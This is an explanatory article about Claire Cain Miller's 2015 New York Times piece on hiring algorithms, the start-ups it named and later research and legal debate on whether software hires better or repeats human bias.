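# Claire Cain Miller's "Can an Algorithm Hire Better Than a Human?" and the dispute over hiring software

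## What the 2015 article reported

The New York Times published Claire Cain Miller's "Can an Algorithm Hire Better Than a Human?" online on 25 June 2015 in The Upshot, a section it had started the year before for explanatory reporting based on data and research. Miller, who had earlier covered technology companies, wrote there about work, gender and family life. Her article described start-ups that sold software for finding, matching and judging job candidates. It covered both the claim that software could reduce human bias and the worry that it could reproduce that bias. This account relies on published summaries of the article, not the full text.

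### Hiring software in 2015

A hiring algorithm is software that finds, scores, ranks or rejects job candidates, using either written rules or patterns learned from data. A rule might discard every application for a nursing post that lacks a nursing licence. A learned model needs training data, such as ten years of past applications and their outcomes, and a target, which is the outcome its builders want it to predict. The target could be getting an interview, getting the job or staying in it. The choice matters a good deal because a model that predicts who got an interview reflects what earlier recruiters liked, not who turned out to be good at the work. Nancy Rothbard, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that such tools suited jobs where skill is clearly tied to performance. She expected them to be hard to get right in the many jobs where nobody is sure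 what to measure.

By 2015 firms were collecting data that went well beyond the résumé. The law professor Pauline Kim's *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) describes firms that collected applicants' social-media habits, including how many contacts they had and how often they posted. Other firms were developing computer games that logged how long a player hesitated before each decision, hoping to find patterns that distinguish successful employees. Firms also applied these methods to existing employees. MIT Technology Review's *Hired and Fired by Algorithm* (2015) covers recruiting tools and a product from the analytics company Visier that scored each employee's risk of quitting from facts such as age, salary and time since the last promotion.

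Résumé screening is the first sorting of applications and decides who gets further consideration. Automating it is an obvious choice when applications arrive in the thousands, but unfairness at this stage can easily go unnoticed. In the dispute over hiring software, a proxy is a permitted piece of information that stands in for a protected trait, as a postcode can for race, so deleting race from the records does not necessarily remove its influence. Disparate impact, in US law, occurs when a practice that seems neutral disproportionately harms a protected group, whatever the employer intended. An audit tests whether a hiring process treats groups of candidates differently.

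### The complaint against interviewers

The case for hiring software began with the complaint that interviewers favour candidates who resemble them. Cade Massey of the Wharton School commented in the article on interviewers who have things in common with interviewees, according to Penn Today's *Can an Algorithm Hire Better Than a Human?*, a short notice from Massey's university. The fullest summary, from Social Media Today, gives the example of a recruiter who chooses between two equally qualified candidates by picking the one who went to the recruiter's old college or shares a mutual friend. People who went to the same college often come from similar backgrounds, so this preference can favour candidates from the recruiter's own background. The summary also connects the article to criticism of technology companies over diversity, and notes that women made up 31 percent of Facebook's employees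 at the time.

Recruiters often describe this preference as cultural fit, an interviewer's judgement that a candidate suits the organisation. Lauren Rivera, who studies hiring at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, gave Miller a narrower definition, in which a cultural fit is a person "whose work-related values and style of work support the business strategy". Rivera said that an employer who considers demographic characteristics goes outside that definition and is "getting into discrimination".

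"They're dismissing tons and tons of qualified people," Sheeroy Desai said more bluntly, in a remark that Today's General Counsel's *Are Algorithms Better Recruiters Than Humans?* (2015) quoted on the day the article appeared. As chief executive and co-founder of Gild, one of the start-ups in question, Desai had a product to sell. Constellation Research's *Sheeroy Desai* reproduces an award entry from the same year, with the pitch that recruiters wasted hours a day maintaining their existing systems by hand and needed an automated platform to do the tedious work.

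Massey and Rivera appear as academics with no stake in the six companies the article named. But their remarks in the summaries are about what goes wrong in interviews, and do not show that any of the new products fix those problems. According to Today's General Counsel, supporters of automation expected it to make hiring faster and cheaper and to produce a more diverse workforce, but even they accepted that the process still needed human expertise.

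Some of the article's advice required no algorithm. SelectLeaders (2015), a job board that summarised the article in July, repeats the recommendation that companies ask every candidate the same questions, set tasks that simulate the job, and rely on data. An employer can use a printed form to run a structured interview, which puts the same questions to everyone and scores the answers by a fixed scheme.

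### Six companies and several different tasks

SelectLeaders names all six companies, which sold different things. Gild, Entelo, Textio, Doxa and GapJumpers were start-ups, and Korn Ferry was an established headhunting firm that had begun to use algorithms.

Gild, based in San Francisco, searched for people who had not applied. Its software collected public information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, where programmers share code, and compared the skills it found with an employer's job description. Social Media Today gives the example of a barista who writes brilliant code at night but whose résumé might never mention it. A 2013 Times story had described the software in more detail. Gild reduced thousands of pieces of information to about 300 variables, including the websites a person frequented, the language they used about particular technologies, and the projects they had worked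 on and for how long. It also considered education and college major. The story's main example was Jade Dominguez, a 26-year-old whom Gild had found. He had an average school record and no college education, and had taught himself to program. Vivienne Ming, then Gild's chief scientist, said employers' traditional markers could be "profoundly wrong".

Gild had tried unconventional recruiting when hiring for itself. DuBois (2012), in *How Gild aims to turn tech hiring on its head*, reported that the company needed a programmer but richer Silicon Valley firms were competing for the same well-credentialled local developers, so Desai's team decided to look elsewhere.

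Gild also estimated which programmers were ready to leave their jobs, partly from how long they had been with their current employer. Its customers for this service included Facebook and HBO, according to MIT Technology Review. Entelo did similar work. Nucleus Research's *Entelo breaks data barriers in candidate analysis* (2014) describes a system that built profiles of possible candidates from public internet data before any screening or checking of qualifications.

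People whom this kind of search software misses never learn that there was a job. It is more likely to miss some people than others. For example, a programmer whose employer keeps all its code private leaves little on GitHub for the software to find.

Textio, a Seattle company, analyzed the wording of job advertisements and had no role in assessing or rejecting candidates. Its software predicted whether a posting would attract the right applicants and flagged phrases likely to put some of them off. MIT Technology Review reports that Microsoft is a Textio client and that phrases such as "top tier" and "mission critical" tended to deter women. Britain's Ministry of Defence says it runs its job advertisements and recruiting emails through Textio so that a wider mix of suitably skilled people will apply.

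Doxa, which served women looking for work at technology companies, was only weeks old when the article appeared. It surveyed employees anonymously about their arrival and departure times, weekly hours in meetings, night and weekend work, and perceptions of gender bias. Users took a quiz about their working style, values and preferred benefits, and an algorithm like those on dating sites then suggested companies. Price (2015), in *Looking for a woman-friendly tech job?*, counted ten participating firms, including Lyft, Eventbrite and Instacart, where Doxa's founder, Nathalie Miller, was working when she had the idea.

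Tech.co's *10 Women-Friendly Tech Startups* reported that Doxa would not publish a company's profile until it had 60 survey responses. This was a sensible way to keep a few disgruntled people from determining a profile, but the minimum was high for a small firm. Shyp, one of the ten startups, had only 60 employees. Its head of communications told Price that because Doxa had matched a candidate to the company, "we already know she's probably a good fit". Rivera was wary of the idea of fit, but Doxa at least based it on things a survey can ask about, such as meetings and late nights, rather than on an interviewer's sense of kinship.

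GapJumpers came closest to what the headline suggests. An employer posted a job with a challenge, such as building a web page or writing a social media strategy, and candidates applied by completing it. The company's founder compared the method to the television contest *The Voice*, in which judges listen with their backs to the singer. MPR News' *Blind auditions could give employers a better hiring sense* (2015) reported on its use at Dolby Laboratories. GapJumpers' software ranked the anonymous answers by how well they matched the employer's own. The employer received a list with names only after that, and then began arranging interviews. Candidates were therefore anonymous during the first sorting but not in the interview, which is where Massey's and Rivera's complaint applies.

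Korn Ferry's algorithm, KF4D, calculated the characteristics of an effective leader in a given industry and location, and employers could then compare candidates with that model. This is also assessment, but of would-be executives, who are judged by how closely they resemble successful leaders.

"Algorithmic hiring" in 2015 therefore covered writing advertisements, searching for people, introducing them to employers and judging them. Of the six products as described at the time, only those of GapJumpers and Korn Ferry clearly judged people who were already candidates for a particular job. Entelo also announced a tool for ranking incoming applicants, which would add this kind of judging to its other work. None of the products made the final choice. Whether an algorithm hires better than a human is therefore several questions, because the software could be compared with the person who drafts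 the advertisement, the headhunter or the first person to read the applications.

### What became of the companies

Citadel, a large investment firm, bought Gild. The announcement, in Motu Novu's *Gild*, comes from an adviser to the start-up and is mostly congratulation.

SilkRoad Technology, best known for software that helps new employees settle in, took over Entelo's technology in August 2022 and made Entelo's chief executive its own (SilkRoad Technology, 2022). By then, the technology's selling points included finding candidates from underrepresented groups by gender, race, ethnicity and veteran status, which is close to the opposite of a blind audition. SilkRoad renamed itself Rival in November 2023 and was later sold to EVA Equity Partners (Lincoln International, *Rival has been sold to EVA Equity Partners*).

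Textio is still in business, and its history bears most directly on the article's question. In 2019 it went from advising on the wording of job descriptions to helping write them, with a product called Textio Flow (Lev-Ram, 2019, *Textio’s New Tool Will Take the Words Right Out of Your Mouth*). Later it turned to interviews because, it says in *Building AI for HR since 2014*, customers kept reporting better pools of candidates but "great hires didn't always follow". Textio blames improvised questions and gut decisions. In March 2026 it launched Lavalier, which writes structured interview guides, prompts interviewers as they talk and collects the evidence afterwards. Textio's explanation is also a sales pitch for its next product, but it is an unusual admission for a firm founded on the conviction that better job posts attract better candidates.

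Its chief executive, Colleen Gallagher, also still holds the 2015 position on human expertise. In Textio's *Lavalier Launches Skills Matrix to Visually Map Candidate Experience to Role Requirements*, Gallagher said the makers of most AI interview tools want to score candidates and tell employers whom to hire, and added, "we think that's backwards".

The two smallest firms, Doxa and GapJumpers, are harder to trace, and what eventually happened to them is unclear. Doxa had planned to raise $1.5 million in the summer of 2015, but Nathalie Miller struggled to find investors and took a full-time job at CODE2040, a non-profit that matches Black and Latino software engineers with technology companies. On The Dot's *Nathalie Miller* describes her as still building Doxa alongside that job. GapJumpers was operating in December 2015, when RNZ's *How to stop workplace discrimination with 'blind auditions'*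 (2015) featured its co-founder Petar Vujosevic.

Korn Ferry, the one company of the six that was not a start-up, has grown. On 1 September 2026 it completed its purchase of AMS, a British firm to which employers outsource their recruitment, and the combined business has nearly 17,000 staff (Korn Ferry, 2026). The price was about £850 million, according to Consultancy.uk's *Korn Ferry acquires global recruitment specialist AMS for £850 million* (2026). These outcomes are little evidence of whether the products chose well, because companies fail to raise money, or find a buyer, for many reasons besides the quality of their predictions.

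### How others used the article

Legal scholars cited the article as a report on what employers were doing. Kim, who argues that data-driven hiring can worsen inequality even where nobody intends it, cites Miller twice, first for the statement that employers increasingly rely on data tools to make personnel decisions, and then for the narrower statement that some services screen large pools of applicants and automate the choice of the most promising. Of the start-ups Miller named, GapJumpers fits that narrower description but Textio does not. The article is good evidence that such tools were on the market and finding customers, but much weaker evidence of how many employers used them or what happened to the applicants.

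The summaries focus on the remedy and contain little about the danger that software might pick up the prejudices it was supposed to remove. Miller returned to that subject within two months, in an interview with the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork about bias in algorithms. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil listed the interview first in mathbabe's *Links about big bad data* (2015), a reading list on the dark side of big data. She highlighted a point she called somewhat surprising, that fairness is not automatic and that making sure an algorithm is not racist requires taking race into account when testing it.

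## The case that software can choose better than people

Hiring software does not have to be very accurate to improve on recruiters whose judgement varies from one candidate to the next. Suppose two people send in equally good applications. One recruiter reads the first on Monday morning, and a colleague who shares the second candidate's hobby reads the other on Friday afternoon. The candidates may well get different answers. A fixed formula would give them the same score. It could give too much weight to grades and too little to experience, but it would apply the same weights to everyone, and tiredness or a shared hobby would not affect the score. The argument therefore depends on how much human judgement varies and how far similarity sways it.

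### How people choose

The employers in Rivera's *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012) had a much looser idea of cultural fit than the one she gave Miller. Rivera interviewed 120 people who hired for elite investment banks, law firms and consulting firms, 40 in each industry. She also spent nine months as an unpaid recruiting intern inside one firm. She could not sit in on interviews there, but she talked to the interviewers afterwards and listened to the committee choose.

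More than half of the evaluators called fit the most important criterion at the interview stage, above analytical thinking and communication. They usually used "fit" to mean how candidates spent their free time. About four-fifths used some version of the "airplane test", asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate.

Rivera also showed them résumés of invented candidates. One, Blake, had good enough grades, relevant work experience and sports that included lacrosse and squash. A hiring manager at a "scrappy" law firm rejected Blake because of the sports. The human resources manager at a more genteel investment bank picked Blake and mentioned lacrosse as a point in favour.

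Rivera used the résumés to start conversations, not to run a controlled experiment. Such preferences probably matter most at firms that recruit only at top universities. Her evidence is about how firms chose, and does not show that the people they rejected would have done better work. The interviewers were also following their firms' rules, which required them to assess fit, partly in the hope that people who resembled their colleagues would stay longer.

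*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that recruiters are inconsistent. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool scored the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs. The recruiters' scores and their predictive accuracy varied with the time of day. Recruiters also tended to let the first answer influence their marks for the rest, and they bunched their ratings together, which made it harder to tell candidates apart. The software's scores were steadier through the day and more spread out.

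Scientific American's *How Data Beats Intuition at Making Selection Decisions* describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Kuncel, Klieger, Connelly and Ones. It found that a simple algorithm outperformed human judgement by over 25 percent in choosing among job applicants. The data alone also did better than experts who knew the job and the organisation and combined the data with their own judgement. The 25 percent refers to how well predictions matched later outcomes, so an employer should not expect 25 percent more good hires. An algorithm of this kind only combines measurements, and someone still has to decide what to measure, which was the difficulty Rothbard raised.

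### A test score against managers' judgement

Employers seldom let a formula alone decide whom to hire; more often, a manager sees a score and is free to ignore it. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied this arrangement at 15 firms that hired for the same low-skilled service job. They could not name the job but compared it to data entry, marking standardised tests and call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and how they would handle work situations. An algorithm fitted to the performance of earlier workers then rated each applicant green, yellow or red.

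The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the economists could compare workers hired with and without it and adjust for differences between places and dates. Quartz reported from the first version of the paper that the data covered 300,000 workers and that people stayed 15 percent longer after testing began. In the 2017 revision, which covers nearly 266,000 hires, the increase in length of stay is just over 25 percent with a method that allows for workers who had not yet left, and about 14 percent when only those who had left are counted.

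The economists then looked at managers who overrode the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made about a fifth of the exceptions open to them, but some made many more than others. Workers hired by managers who made more exceptions left sooner. A firm whose managers rarely made exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15 percent longer than one whose managers often did (the 90th).

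This was not an experiment, and the result could have explanations other than poor judgment by managers. The records show hires but not offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overridden the ratings. But the result held when the economists kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as hires. Managers might also have noticed that a particular month's green applicants were unusually weak. To check, the economists followed applicants who were passed over but hired in a later month. Greens passed over for reds stayed about 14 percent longer than those reds, and yellows passed over for reds stayed about 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed only 4 percent longer than those yellows, and that estimate is imprecise.

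Length of stay is a reasonable measure of quality in this job. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, and every firm paid for training that could last several weeks, so early departures were expensive. But people also leave because they have found something better, and a slow worker can stay for years. The data included output per hour for about a quarter of the hires. Managers who made more exceptions did not get faster workers, which counts against the theory that they were accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work. The test seems to have been good at finding people who would stay, but it did not clearly raise output, and green workers were no more productive than red ones.

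Hoffman and colleagues caution against applying the result to every job. The managers in their data generally did not supervise the people they hired, and the employees did not work in teams. In more skilled jobs, a manager's private impression of a candidate may be more useful.

### Overriding the résumé screeners

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment on more skilled work. A large company trained a model on four years of applications for software engineering jobs, several hundred thousand in all. The model learned to predict the company's own past decisions about whom to offer a job, using each applicant's education, past employers, listed skills and résumé wording.

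Over roughly a year, the model scored about 40,000 new applications and flagged some 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10 percent. Half of the flagged candidates, chosen at random, got a guaranteed interview, and the other half went through the usual human screening. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment.

The human screeners would have interviewed about half of the flagged candidates anyway. The guarantee brought in another 30 percent, whom the screeners would have rejected, most often for lack of qualifications. These additional candidates were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates whom both the model and the screeners had chosen, and 18 percent more likely to accept. Once hired, they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, a moderate difference.

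Productivity here meant lines of code added and deleted per day. This measure is crude because a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines, but colleagues reviewed every contribution and the company did not reward volume.

The model also increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges and people with no referral or previous experience. Interviewers rated the candidates it chose about the same as the screeners' candidates on general aptitude, and higher on cultural fit and leadership. The higher rating for cultural fit counts against the view that only a person can recognise it.

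In a further test, screeners who knew that the model had approved a candidate agreed with it 85 percent of the time, excluding candidates who had withdrawn, compared with 60 percent for screeners who did not know. Their ratings also did not improve predictions once the model's score was available, so a person reviewing the software's choices may contribute less than an employer expects.

The experiment covered one job at one location of one company. The coin flip could only grant interviews, and no candidate lost one because the model rated their résumé poorly. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using software to find candidates whom people overlook than for letting software reject candidates.

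### How a model can be less biased than its training data

Surprisingly, a model trained on a company's past decisions can choose more of the people those decisions neglected. Cowgill argues that this happens because the old decisions were inconsistent as well as biased. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (2019), which sets out the theory, Cowgill compares inconsistent decisions to accidental A/B tests. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a web page to different users to see which works better.

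In a hypothetical example, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two candidates to interview. One comes from a stronger group, whose members pass the interview with probability *p*₁, and the other from a weaker group, whose members pass with a lower probability *p*₀. The recruiter is biased towards the weaker group, but mood, weather or some other irrelevant influence leads them to pick the candidate from the stronger group in a share *q* of choices, assumed to be no more than half.

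The company keeps a record of who received an offer, but not of who got an interview. A candidate who never had an interview therefore looks the same in the data as one who failed. A model trained on this record learns an offer rate of *q* × *p*₁ for the stronger group and (1 − *q*) × *p*₀ for the weaker one. It then picks whichever group has the higher rate, every time. It will choose the stronger group if

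*q* × *p*₁ > (1 − *q*) × *p*₀, which is the same as *q* > *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁).

In a hypothetical case where 60 percent of the stronger group and 20 percent of the weaker group would pass, the threshold is 25 percent.

| Recruiter picks the stronger candidate | Offers to stronger group, per 100 choices | Offers to weaker group, per 100 choices | Model then always picks | Passes per 100 interviews: recruiter | Passes per 100 interviews: model |
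|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 20 | Weaker | 20 | 20 |
| 20% of the time | 12 | 16 | Weaker | 28 | 20 |
| 30% of the time | 18 | 14 | Stronger | 32 | 60 |
| 50% of the time | 30 | 10 | Stronger | 40 | 60 |

A perfectly consistent recruiter gives the model no exceptions to learn from, so it copies the recruiter's bias. At 20 percent inconsistency, the model does worse than the recruiter because it eliminates the lapses that had let some strong candidates through. Above the threshold, there are enough accidental interviews for the stronger group's results to show up in the data, and the model does better than the recruiter.

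The threshold is lower when the neglected group is much stronger, because a few interviews granted by chance can reveal a large difference. If the stronger group's pass rate were only 25 percent, the recruiter would have to pick its members about 44 percent of the time before the model favored them. Even a model that favors the stronger group underrates it. In the 30 percent row, the stronger group's offer rate is about 1.3 times the weaker group's, although its true pass rate is three times as high. The two ratios match only if the recruiter was choosing at random, so Cowgill expects training on real records to reduce bias but not remove it.

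The mechanism can also fail if interviewers unfairly mark down the stronger group. The record of who passed is then biased, and beyond a certain point no amount of inconsistency in the selection will correct it. The lapses must also be random. A recruiter who gives a chance only to the most outstanding members of a group does not reveal how the group as a whole would perform. Cowgill accepts that historical bias about traits such as race or gender may be too consistent for a model to overcome, even where past decisions about college majors or grades are inconsistent enough for it to learn from.

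The records of careful, consistent experts may therefore be worse training data for a hiring model than those of erratic recruiters. If a model reproduces past decisions very accurately, that may be because the decisions contained little noise, in which case the model has probably copied their bias too. Once software makes all the choices, recruiters' inconsistency no longer provides accidental experiments.

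The results at the software company are more certain than the claim that noise explains them. Cowgill states in his 2020 draft that the strongest effects came through candidates whom recruiters had evaluated inconsistently, but the sections that should demonstrate this contain only headings.

### Interviews conducted by software

The newest experiments test software that talks to candidates. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The experiment randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The recruiters and the agent followed the same interview guide. A human recruiter reviewed every interview and a standardised test before deciding whether to make an offer. According to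 *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, the main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to a human or AI interviewer.

Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that 9.73 percent of applicants assigned to an AI interviewer received an offer, against 8.70 percent of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12 percent. The AI group was also 18 percent more likely to start work and 17 percent more likely to be in the job a month later. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be of lower quality.

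Those last two figures count everyone who applied, so they partly reflect the larger number of offers. Among people who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6 percent more likely to start and 6 percent more likely to last the month. These modest gains are a better guide to whether the firm was choosing better people. In the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel add that the extra hires came with no decline in productivity. They credit the agent's consistency, since it followed a structure more closely while still responding to what each applicant said.

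Five percent of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical faults affected 7 percent of interviews. But 78 percent of applicants who had a choice picked the AI, and 3.3 percent of those it interviewed reported gender discrimination, compared with 6 percent of those interviewed by people. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, though this does not undermine the experiment, which was randomised and preregistered. He told Chicago Booth that the current technology probably suits high-volume, structured roles best.

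Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, tested AI interviews for junior technical jobs on the recruitment platform micro1, where two of the authors work. In their first experiment, 1,108 candidates completed an AI interview. For each candidate, the recruiter was randomly given either the interview report or only the résumé and an automated résumé score. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which information the recruiters had seen. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46 percent passed, compared with 29 percent of those shortlisted without it. A second experiment, in a live hiring process with 34,493 applications, found a difference of 20 percentage points, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true difference could be zero.

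The reports helped check candidates' claims about their skills. About 21 percent of the candidates who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent expert who reviewed 60 recordings agreed with 96 percent of the AI's judgements on this point. But Aka and colleagues have no data on how the hires performed, so "better" in their study means more likely to satisfy another human interviewer.

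In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, the software itself judged the candidates. Its scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether candidates would have a job a year later and how senior that job would be. Shortlists based on its scores would have raised the share of women by over 10 percentage points and the share of candidates from underrepresented racial minorities by over 7 points. But whether someone has a job a year later reflects other employers' decisions, so it is only indirect evidence of how well that person works.

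The same study found that many applicants dropped out before any scoring began. Requiring them to record answers to set questions, with no interviewer present, cut the share who continued with their application by about 53 percent, compared with 20 percent for a live online interview. The requirement put off some of the best-qualified applicants, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording. In a follow-up survey experiment, people saw recorded interviews as less fair and assumed that more candidates were competing for the job. Aka and colleagues had a similar problem with their conversational AI interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. Three-quarters of the people they invited never finished it.

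## The case that software repeats human bias

A hiring model learns from an employer's records, so it can pick up old prejudices along with good judgement. It can score women lower even if nobody at the company dislikes women. Barocas and Selbst (2014) made this argument to lawyers in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, the year before Miller's article appeared. They wrote that the resulting discrimination is almost always unintentional, which makes its source unusually hard to find or to explain to a court.

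### How bias gets in

Bias can enter when an employer chooses the target, the outcome a model is trained to predict. An employer looking for good salespeople could choose revenue, length of stay or supervisors' ratings, and each would favour somewhat different applicants. In *Help Wanted*, a report for the advocacy group Upturn, Rieke and Bogen (2018) consider an employer whose performance ratings favour men. A model trained on those ratings might predict that men will do better, and the prediction would be correct by the employer's own measure. Using past interview decisions as the target has the same weakness.

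The records may also include too few people from some groups. A company that has hired few women has few examples of successful women, so its predictions about women will be less reliable. Small or unbalanced records also produce chance correlations. Rieke and Bogen report that one résumé-screening company found that its model used the name Jared and high-school lacrosse as strong predictors of success. Lacrosse had also helped Blake, the invented candidate in Rivera's interviews, at the more genteel bank.

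Proxies are harder to deal with when they predict something real. Kim describes a company that found that the distance between home and work strongly predicted which employees would stay. A long commute is a plausible reason to quit. But discrimination has shaped where people live in many American cities, so a preference for short commutes would probably exclude more applicants of some races than others. An employer can avoid passing on the effects of housing discrimination by dropping the commuting data, but its predictions will lose some accuracy.

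These mistakes tend to last because an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects goes to work elsewhere, and the employer's records never show the error.

### An invented example

Suppose a company receives 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B, and 80 people in each group would do the job well. The groups also have the same spread of experience, which makes no difference in this job. The recruiters think it does, so they interview the most experienced applicants, but they set a lower bar for group A and interview 60 people from A and 30 from B.

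The company then trains a model on these records to predict who got an interview. It deletes group membership but keeps the postcodes, and the two groups live in different parts of town, so the model learns a separate bar for each set of postcodes. With the same mix of applicants the next year, it picks 60 people from A and 30 from B. The selection rates are 60 percent and 30 percent, a ratio of 0.5. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The company would have to interview 48 people from B to reach 0.8.

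Deleting the postcodes would work in this simple case. The 30 most experienced people in each group would get top scores. The next 30 in each group would tie, because the recruiters had interviewed all of those from A and none of those from B. If the company drew lots for its remaining 30 places, it would interview about 45 people from each group. But real résumés contain many more clues, such as schools, clubs and names, and an employer can seldom remove them all.

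Now suppose the company changes the target to success in the job. It had hired one in three of the people it interviewed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 100 | 100 |
| Interviewed | 60 | 30 |
| Hired | 20 | 10 |
| Hired and did well | 16 | 8 |
| Not hired, but would have done well | 64 | 72 |

Eighty percent of the hires from each group did well, so a model trained on these results has no basis for preferring group A. This is an improvement, but it rests on little evidence. One more failure among the ten hires from group B would cut that group's success rate to 70 percent. The company also has no results for 170 of its 200 applicants, and it cannot know the numbers in the last row.

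*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes a common shortcut for handling that gap, which is to assume that applicants who never got an interview would not have been hired. If the company in the example counts everyone it did not hire as a failure, the success rates become 16 percent for group A and 8 percent for group B, and the ratio is again 0.5.

### Why deleting race or sex is not enough

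Computer scientists call the simplest remedy "fairness through unawareness". *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) sets out and criticises this definition, under which an algorithm is fair as long as it doesn't explicitly use protected traits. The problem is that other data can act as proxies for those traits. Cynthia Dwork, whom Miller interviewed later in the summer of 2015, and her colleagues had already described this problem as "redundant encodings" in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011).

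Removing a trait such as race from a model's data can even make the model less fair. *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from college admissions. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race than for equally good students of another. A model without data on race can't correct for the difference. With that data, it could learn that students from the first group get better college grades than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions. But antidiscrimination law often tries to prevent decisions that consider race, and Kleinberg and colleagues say the legal position in such a case is not entirely clear.

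An employer can discriminate even if it selects the same share of each group. It could interview 30 percent of each but deliberately choose the weakest applicants from one, perhaps to make that group look unqualified. *Fairness Through Awareness* therefore proposes that similar individuals should get similar treatment. This requires a measure of how similar any two applicants are for the purpose of the job. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a summer job in a shop counts as much as an unpaid internship at a bank. The standard makes that judgement explicit, but people who disagree about merit will also disagree about the measure.

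### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon was building its own hiring software when Miller's article appeared. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the project based on interviews with five anonymous people familiar with it. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, had been working since 2014 on programs that would search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

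Amazon trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the system's ratings of candidates for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

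Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the terms it had found, but Dastin's sources said the models might still find other ways to discriminate. Redundant encodings make this hard to prevent in practice, because an engineer who removes "women's" from a list of 50,000 terms may not think to look for "captured".

Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and its results were almost random, so it is a poor example of an accurate but unfair model. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin does not report what outcome the models were predicting, so it is unclear whether they copied recruiters' preference for men or learned what a typical applicant looked like.

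The sources said Amazon's recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. There is no public count of women who lost an interview because of the tool.

### Whether the law is to blame

American law has allowed challenges to neutral-looking rules since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power required a high-school diploma for promotion, which made far fewer Black employees eligible. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with performance and ruled against the company. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.

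Barocas and Selbst saw that this defence might protect nearly any hiring model, because data mining is designed to find whatever correlates with success at work. Kim likewise objects that it is circular to ask whether a model is "job related" when it was built from correlations with job performance. Kim thinks it is better to ask what the correlation means, and whether it reflects a cause that will still operate when the employer hires the next person.

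Kim calls the harm "classification bias", which occurs when an employer sorts or scores workers in a way that worsens inequality along lines such as race or sex. Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" people in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of a protected trait. Kim argues that this text already prohibits classification bias, and that courts do not have to stretch rules designed for written tests to cover it.

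Ajunwa (2020) argues in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* that it is a mistake to treat biased software as mainly a technical problem. In Ajunwa's view, much of the bias arises because American courts routinely defer to employers about what makes a good employee, even when the criteria are as vague as cultural fit. Software then applies those criteria to far more people. In earlier research on hiring platforms, Ajunwa and Daniel Greene found that manuals from one maker, Unicru, encouraged customers to "clone your best people". An employer with a mostly white, male sales team who followed this advice would hire more white men.

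Ajunwa would treat an employer's failure to audit its hiring software and correct any disparate impact as initial evidence of intentional discrimination, which the employer would have to rebut. Ajunwa would also make software makers liable, an issue that later reached court in *Mobley v. Workday*. The argument fits Rivera's evidence well, since the firms in that study had told interviewers to assess fit and no software was involved. But stricter law alone would not let an employer find out how the people it rejected would have performed.

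### Whether software makes discrimination easier to find

Kleinberg and colleagues reply that human decisions are harder to investigate than a model's. A recruiter accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why one candidate seemed better. An investigator can change one item on a résumé and run the model again. The investigator can also check which data the builders trained it on and what outcome they chose to predict. None of this requires reading the code, which does not reveal what a complicated model will do.

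They distinguish the program that scores applicants from the program that uses past data to build it. People make most of their choices when setting up the second program, so they would look for discrimination there. If a model favours men, the cause could be the outcome it was trained to predict, the training data or the information about each applicant. It could also be a real difference in qualifications that arose earlier, for example from unequal schools. An investigator can test these explanations separately, which is rarely possible with a hiring committee.

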